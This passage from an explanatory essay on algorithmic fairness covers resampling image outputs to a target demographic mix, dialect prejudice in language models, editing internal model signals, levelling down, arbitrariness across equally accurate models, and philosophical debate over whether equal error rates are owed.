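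Suppose a publisher wants ten pictures of doctors, each equally likely to show a man or a woman. The method first flips ten virtual coins, which might come up as six women and four men. It then requests pictures until it has at least six of women and four of men, and returns a random selection with those numbers. The publisher doesn't need to know how often the model draws women. Jiang and colleagues prove that the attributes of the returned pictures follow the chosen distribution exactly, provided the model sometimes produces every attribute the user wants. They also prove that, for large batches, no other method with the same guarantee could reduce the number of requests by more than a small share without knowing how often the model produces each attribute.

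The method needs many requests when an attribute is rare. If only a tenth of the doctors a model generates are women, a batch of 100 pictures that averages half women takes a mean of at least 500 requests. If the model never generates a woman doctor, the method cannot supply one. A second version stops once the mix is close enough to the target. In a simulation with eight attributes, it came close to the target with about two requests per returned output.

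Selecting among a model's outputs is less worthwhile when a better prompt already corrects most of the imbalance. Jiang and colleagues asked the image model HiDream for 1,000 portraits of a person working in medicine, then sorted them into 16 combinations of sex, age and race. Only three combinations appeared, all of them young women. When they asked for a specific combination each time, the model produced all 16, and 97% of the pictures matched the request.

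Prompts were much less reliable for group photographs with a specified mix of three people, where only 22% matched. Selection still brought the overall mix close to the target, using about 12 requests per picture. Prompts also often failed when GPT-5.5 had to invent patients from neighbourhoods with a given level of social vulnerability, where only about 35% matched. Naming a county instead gave a more even mix and reduced the number of requests needed for an exact result from 21 per patient to fewer than two.

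The method needs a classifier to sort the outputs, in this case GPT-5.5, and the classifier's mistakes about a person's apparent race or sex carry over into the result. The user also has to choose the target mix, and Jiang and colleagues take no position on which mix is fair.

By design, the method leaves the portrayal of each group unchanged. If a model always draws women doctors as young and smiling, selecting by sex alone will return more young, smiling women. In the experiments, face-recognition software judged that 95% of pairs of HiDream portraits from the same demographic combination showed the same person, compared with 4% for another image model, Flux. Selection can make every group appear equally often in HiDream's pictures, but each group will still consist largely of near-identical faces.

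### Dialect prejudice

Written outputs can look fair while a bias remains in the model. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarizes and extends. Hofmann's team gave language models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives describing the speaker. Most of the models associated AAVE with more negative traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s.

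The same models were much more positive when the prompts named the speakers' race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training taught the models to avoid openly racist statements but left the association with dialect in place.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences and added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts presented the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, the models gave negative adjectives about 17% more probability after African American Vernacular English than after Standard American English, and positive adjectives about 11% less. All ten models favoured negative adjectives when the speaker was presented as a roommate. When the speaker was presented as a neighbour, Nigerian Pidgin more than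 doubled the probability of "foreign".

The evidence is weaker for Pidgin than for the American dialect. Pidgin raised the probability of positive adjectives too, and "reliable" gained more than "unreliable", which looks more like confusion than prejudice. Overall, the effects were only modestly larger than those of a trivial change, such as whether the speaker liked red or blue. The study measured probabilities, not decisions, so it doesn't show how often a person would lose a home.

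Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that the bias grew when a model saw tweets in both dialects together. Further training to treat the dialects alike reduced average disparities for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared them. An employer that checks a model on single applications could therefore miss a bias that appears when the model ranks candidates.

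A filter that looks for offensive words or mentions of race cannot catch this kind of prejudice, because a model can label a writer unreliable without producing either. Group-specific thresholds don't depend on what the text says. If an employer knows which applicants write in a dialect and how well similar people have performed, it can measure the gap in true positive rates between groups and close it as with any other score. Few employers will have such records, and a model that writes references or gives advice produces no score to adjust.

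### Changing the model's internal signals

Someone who can run an open model can intervene before it produces any text. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first find words that strongly tilt the model's guesses about a person's group, such as "nurturing" for sex. They then estimate how much each input to the network's last layer contributes to the tilt, and fix the largest contributors at a constant value. The method has a "forward" version, which starts from the stereotyped word and examines the predicted group, and a "backward" version, which starts from the group and examines the predicted words.

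The table compares both versions with two repairs that use only prompts, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The BBQ columns show accuracy on questions with too little information to answer and on questions with enough. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation than the opposite one.

| Method | BBQ, too little information | BBQ, enough information | Pronoun gap |
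|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 54.5% | 91.2% | 25.3 |
| Prompt asks the model to avoid bias | 75.1% | 86.1% | 16.2 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 87.7% | 73.0% | 71.2 |
| Signals fixed, forward version | 66.5% | 88.9% | 5.1 |
| Signals fixed, backward version | 74.5% | 89.0% | 1.0 |

Having the model review its own answers made it much better at identifying questions that the text couldn't answer, but it then missed many answers that the text did contain. Du and colleagues could not detect this drawback because they left out the questions with enough information. Fixing internal signals had a smaller drawback and nearly closed the pronoun gap. Bias remained on another test, where the unrepaired model favored the gender stereotype in 77% of cases and the repaired models did so in about 69% (50% would be neutral).

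Changing a model's internals can also reduce bias by damaging the model. An older method of the same type cut a smaller Llama model's pronoun gap to 0.25 points, but the model then gave neither of the two pronouns in 13% of its answers. Lin and colleagues note that a model producing random text would show almost no bias, much as a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalized odds.

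Their method changes only what enters the last layer, so any bias in earlier layers stays there. The tests used explicit group names or occupations, not dialect. Whether the method would reduce the prejudice Hofmann's team found is therefore unknown.

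## If the gap between groups closes, are people treated more fairly?

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap in error rates, but it helps nobody. Milder repairs can also close a gap by making decisions worse for the group that the model served better, which philosophers call levelling down. One example is the repair that cut group A's accuracy from 85% to 70% without benefiting group B.

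### Equality that helps nobody

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in algorithmic fairness and rarely justified. They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. Suppose that 1,000 people in each group will develop cancer, and that the system flags 900 of the white patients and 700 of the black patients. The hospital can flag more black patients with borderline scores, which catches another 100 cases but causes more false alarms. If it cannot handle any more false alarms, the true positive rates stay at 90% for white patients and 80% for black patients. To equalise these rates, as equal opportunity requires, the hospital would have to stop flagging 100 white patients who will develop cancer, without making any black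 patient better off.

Standard methods tend to close the gap by raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's, because they look for the most accurate decisions that satisfy the constraint, and changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least. Raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other group's would mean changing decisions about which the model is more confident, and accuracy would fall further. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both produced gains for one sex and losses for the other.

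Researchers usually report only the gap between groups, not each group's own rate, which hides these losses. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of computer-vision systems in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered the average true positive rate of every group. At the Ontario college, too, one repair narrowed the gap but dropped thousands of struggling students from the advisers' lists.

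The philosophical objection to levelling down is that an outcome can hardly be better if it is better for nobody. Someone who valued only equality would have to disagree. If a lifeboat with three people will sink unless one goes overboard, they would have to prefer that all three drown. Few egalitarians believe this, because they also care how well people's lives go. But a gap between groups measures only equality, so a developer who minimizes it acts as if only equality mattered, probably without meaning to.

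Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ordered it to desegregate them. Black and white residents then had equal access because nobody could use the pools, but the closure showed that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

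### Random repairs and better information

Some repairs close the gap by making random decisions for some members of the better-predicted group. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) summarizes three objections to this. It wastes information that the decision-maker has. It also treats members of the same group unfairly, because the people it harms are picked by chance and their predictions need not be the least certain. Finally, neither group has a reason to want it, since decisions get worse for one group and stay the same for the other.

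These objections are strongest when a repair works from yes/no predictions, because thresholds on a finely graded score can often be set without deciding any cases at random. But making the threshold stricter for one group can still help nobody.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information about the people who are hardest to classify, as doctors do when they order tests until they are confident of a diagnosis. In one version, the decision-maker asks more questions of one group than of the other. In a second version, the decision-maker keeps asking about each person until the predicted probability is high or low enough to decide.

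Tests of the group version used a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, to predict poverty, and American income data. Like the random repair of Pleiss and colleagues, it could equalize one error rate between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. But with the same average number of questions per person, it gave both groups substantially lower error rates than the random repair did. The people who have to answer more questions spend more time and give up more privacy. A buyer who receives only a finished score cannot use the method.

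### Scarce goods and minimum standards

Taking something from one group is easier to defend when someone else receives it. If a hospital programme has 100 places, a place that one patient loses goes to another. In Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation, the places that healthier white patients lost went to sicker black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses of this kind. For example, a college may be unable to fund women's sports at the level of men's, so equality may require cutting the men's budget. Cancer predictions are different because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

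They also think levelling down might be justified as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents supported the decision. A developer could similarly make a model worse for a company's main customers until the company improved it for everyone else. That might work for a shopping app, but would be hard to justify for a medical test.

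Where goods are not scarce, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the minimum true positive rate were 80%, the hospital would meet it with rates of 90% for white patients and 80% for black patients. Lowering the rate for white patients would help nobody, and the constraint gives the hospital no reason to do it.

An experiment on income data compared two ways of adjusting separate thresholds for men and women. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Requiring a minimum rate raised the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the men's, but overall accuracy was lower for the same remaining gap. The plotted results came from the training data, so the trade-offs would be less tidy on new cases.

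Deciding how high to set a minimum rate is hard. A minimum approval rate is also easy to meet by approving everyone, which in lending would harm people who can't repay.

### Equally fair models, different decisions

Two models can have the same error rates but make mistakes about different people. Suppose two equally accurate credit models each wrongly refuse 10 of every group's 100 people who would repay, so neither model has a gap between groups. If no one is wrongly refused by both, then 20 of those people in each group would get a loan or be refused depending on which model the lender happened to install.

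Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that such disagreement can extend to everyone. Ten models, each with an error rate of 10%, can be equally accurate in every group without sharing any mistakes. Every person then gets a wrong answer from one model and the right answer from the other nine.

A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between equally accurate models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues give a simple example. Without a constraint, one threshold is the most accurate, but its average gap between groups in true and false positive rates is 15 points. A limit of 10 points excludes that threshold and leaves two others tied for most accurate. Someone whose score lies between the two passes or fails depending on which one the developer picks, and there is no reason of accuracy or fairness to prefer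 either.

They then looked for the effect in real data. They trained three types of model ten times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then applied five fairness interventions to the results. On Brazilian college entrance exams, the repair was excellent by the usual standards. The average gap between white or Asian students and all others fell from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

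The interventions made some students' predictions depend much more on the random seed. In one student-performance task, the repaired models consistently agreed on roughly half of the students, but for 20% of students the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. The effect varied by method, and one intervention produced models that agreed on 90% of the students in the Brazilian data.

These experiments mainly measure arbitrariness by the standard deviation of a person's scores across the ten models, which probably overstates how much arbitrariness the repairs added. If half the ordinary models score someone at 0.49 and half at 0.51, their decisions conflict, but the standard deviation is only about 0.01. If the repaired models split the same way but give scores of 0 and 1, the decisions conflict just as much, but the standard deviation is about 0.5. Long and colleagues note that repaired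 models tend to give scores close to 0 and 1, so part of the increase may reflect more extreme scores rather than more conflicting decisions.

Their remedy is to average several repaired models. With 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on data about American high-school students, the ensembles' scores varied no more than those of ordinary single models, and the gap between groups stayed small. They also prove that, for any one person, two independent ensembles of m equally weighted models differ by ν or more with a probability of at most

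4e^(−ν²m/2)

This bound is loose. It requires about 880 models to ensure with 95% probability that two ensembles' scores for a person differ by less than 0.1, far more than the experiments needed. Two ensembles can also agree about a person and both be wrong.

### Who is left undecided

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied disagreement that comes from the training data. For each task, they drew 101 random resamples of the training data, with some cases repeated and others left out, and trained a model on each. They then calculated, for each person, the probability that two of these models would agree:

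self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

B is the number of models, of which B₀ give a negative prediction and B₁ a positive one. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for self-consistency to reach 0.75.

For random forests predicting reoffending on the COMPAS data, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was around 0.5, so a court using one of these models would in effect be tossing a coin for those defendants. The pattern was almost identical across races. On a standard income dataset, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

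Cooper and colleagues propose an ensemble that takes a majority vote only when self-consistency reaches a chosen level, here 0.75, and otherwise abstains. Their "super" ensemble takes the vote among ensembles instead of single models. Ensembles agree with each other more often, so it abstains less. The table shows random forest results for people who received a prediction. The mortgage data covers 244,107 New York applications from 2017.

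| Reported false negative rate | Single models, average | Ensemble that abstains | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Incomes, men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| Mortgages, Hispanic applicants | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Mortgages, other applicants | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

The rates fell partly because the ensembles abstained from predicting the hardest cases. On the income data, the people whom the simpler ensemble set aside were disproportionately men, and predictions for them would have been wrong almost 40% of the time. On the mortgage data, the two groups had similar abstention rates. On COMPAS, a random-forest ensemble of the simpler kind would make no prediction for almost half of the defendants, so a judge would have to decide those cases without it. Whether abstaining is fairer therefore depends on what happens to the people who receive no prediction.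 If human review takes months or is itself biased, they may be worse off than those who received one.

Cooper and colleagues claim that most standard data sets show little unfairness once researchers average over many models, and they name the income data as one of two exceptions. The gap varied widely between individual models, so a researcher who trained only a few could easily report a large gap by chance. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates was only 2.1 points.

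The published rates give some reason for doubt. On the income data, single models were wrong about 17% of people, and about a quarter of people had high incomes. If the models had missed at most 12% of high earners, those mistakes would make up no more than 3 of the 17 points. The rest would have to be false positives, so the models would be predicting high incomes for more than a third of people, which is implausible for random forests trained for accuracy. The reported rates may instead be shares of all women and all men, including low earners. Since far fewer women had high incomes, the usual false negative rate could then be higher for women than for men, as Chen and colleagues found when predicting incomes.

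The same doubt applies to the small gap on COMPAS, but not to the findings on self-consistency, which don't use recorded outcomes. Those findings alone are a good reason to train several models and check that a gap appears in most of them before repairing it.

### Are equal error rates owed to anyone?

Some philosophers doubt that unequal error rates are unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven proposed fairness criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. He asks whether a prediction is unfair to someone because of their group, meaning roughly that group membership causes or explains how the algorithm treats them.

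In his counterexample, each person in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm uses that probability as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room the person is in, and no algorithm could predict better. Suppose room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, while room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins should land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the expected results still differ.

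| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it seems absurd to say that it wrongs the people in room B, because their coins are just harder to predict. Applying the equalized-odds repair to these yes/no predictions would mean randomly misreading coins in room A until the algorithm got about 8 of 20 wrong there too.

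On Hedden's view, a gap between groups may be evidence of unfairness, but no one is owed its removal. People may be owed calibration when the same score means different things in different groups. His argument is mainly about predictions, and people can use a perfectly fair prediction unfairly, so the argument leaves some room for other repairs.

In 2020, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman used this difference between predicting and deciding to defend the comparison of error rates. Calibration helps a judge know what to believe about a defendant, but fairness also depends on what the judge does. Detaining a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are different mistakes, and the ratio between their rates may show how a system weighs them. Lippert-Rasmussen reports in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that COMPAS wrongly classified as dangerous 44.9% of black defendants who did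 not reoffend, and missed 28.0% of those who did. The figures for white defendants were 23.5% and 47.7%. The ratio of false positive to false negative rates was therefore 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if the court were more willing to detain harmless people when they were black.

As Hedden notes, Hellman treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, so their positions are closer than they may seem. The coin example shows why unequal ratios aren't proof, since the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the algorithm applies the same threshold to every coin. On Hellman's view, someone repairing outputs who finds an unequal ratio has reason to ask whether the thresholds give too little weight to one group's false positives.

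Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and questions whether fairness requires calibration. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants of either sex. It considers 194 men qualified and is right about 162 of them, or 84%. It considers 66 women qualified and is right about 18, or 27%. The committee's approval is much less reliable for women, yet few people would call the committee biased against men. Sending it identical applications under male and female names, a common test for discrimination, would reveal no bias.

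He tentatively concludes that fairness can sometimes justify adjusting decisions afterwards to equalize error rates, even if this breaks calibration. The example is a weaker reply to Hedden than it first appears, because the committee gives verdicts rather than probabilities. The share of positive verdicts that are correct differs between men and women, but Hedden already denies that this share has to be equal. Still, the example challenges people who defend a tool like COMPAS by saying that its risk labels are equally reliable for every group.

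Another reply is that the mark on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a lender estimates someone's risk from what similar people did in the past. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a paper Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that this difference matters morally. A fairness criterion that isn't necessary for predictions about coins may still be necessary when a system judges people by the behaviour of others. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) argues that calibration, too, may be required in some cases and not in others.

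Calibration is also limited as a way to make a score mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect prediction would be calibrated for every group one could define.

Much of this dispute depends on why one group is harder to predict. Room B's coins are less predictable through no one's doing, but a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone causes some of its own errors.

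### Does a wrong have to be corrected where it arises?

If unfairness lies in the cause of a decision, changing the decision afterwards may not remove it. Suppose a hiring model marks applicants down for career breaks, and women take more breaks than men. An employer could close the gap by adding five points to every woman's score. But a woman who took a break would still rank below an equally able woman who did not, and the second woman would get points for a penalty she never received. Removing the penalty would help the people it harmed. On this view, adjusting the outputs is at best a temporary fix until someone corrects the model.

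Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, are more hopeful about later remedies. They argue that unfairness, unlike a breach of privacy, is often reversible. A credit agency that leaks people's records can pay compensation or watch for fraud, but it cannot make the information secret again. By contrast, when some children can't afford lunch at school, a free lunch programme fully repairs their unequal access to food without changing what their families earn.

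By the same reasoning, the remedy for an unfair model may lie outside the model. A hospital could offer extra screening to patients whose risk its system underestimates. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest expanding screening capacity to avoid levelling down. An employer could interview people whom its software tends to overlook. Such remedies work only if someone can identify the people affected and give them what they missed, which is impossible when they have lost a year to prison or months to a late cancer diagnosis.

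Dwork and Ilvento also prove that a system can be unfair even if every part of it is fair. They mostly use the standard of individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances. Suppose an employer advertises online and bids to reach a random half of all qualified people. A grocery service bids to reach 80% of new parents and 20% of everyone else, which is reasonable because new parents want deliveries more. If the grocery service always outbids the employer, only 10% of qualified new parents see the job advertisement, compared with 40% of other qualified people. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, except in trivial cases, fair rules for two tasks can conflict like this however the system settles competing bids.

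One solution is to pick an advertiser at random before considering who is viewing the page. The chosen advertiser then applies its own rule. If each advertiser is picked half the time, every qualified person has a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement, but the platform shows fewer advertisements overall.

Two groups can also have equal approval rates for each decision but unequal outcomes when decisions combine. Suppose a lender approves each person in group B with a probability of 75%. In group A, it always approves half of the people and approves each of the others with a probability of 50%. Both groups have an approval rate of 75%. But if everyone applies to two such lenders, 93.75% of group B and only 87.5% of group A will get at least one loan.

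These examples are a problem for the view that people should correct unfairness only where it arises. No single rule contains the fault, so someone has to look at the final outcomes and adjust them. The examples are equally a problem for anyone who repairs one model's outputs and assumes that the whole system is now fair.

Even adjusting the final outcomes can fail if the chosen groups are too broad. Suppose the employer notices that its advertisement reaches fewer qualified women than men and raises its bids for women. It now outbids weaker competitors and reaches more women without children, but the grocery service still outbids it for new mothers. The gap between men and women can close completely while qualified new mothers still don't see the job.
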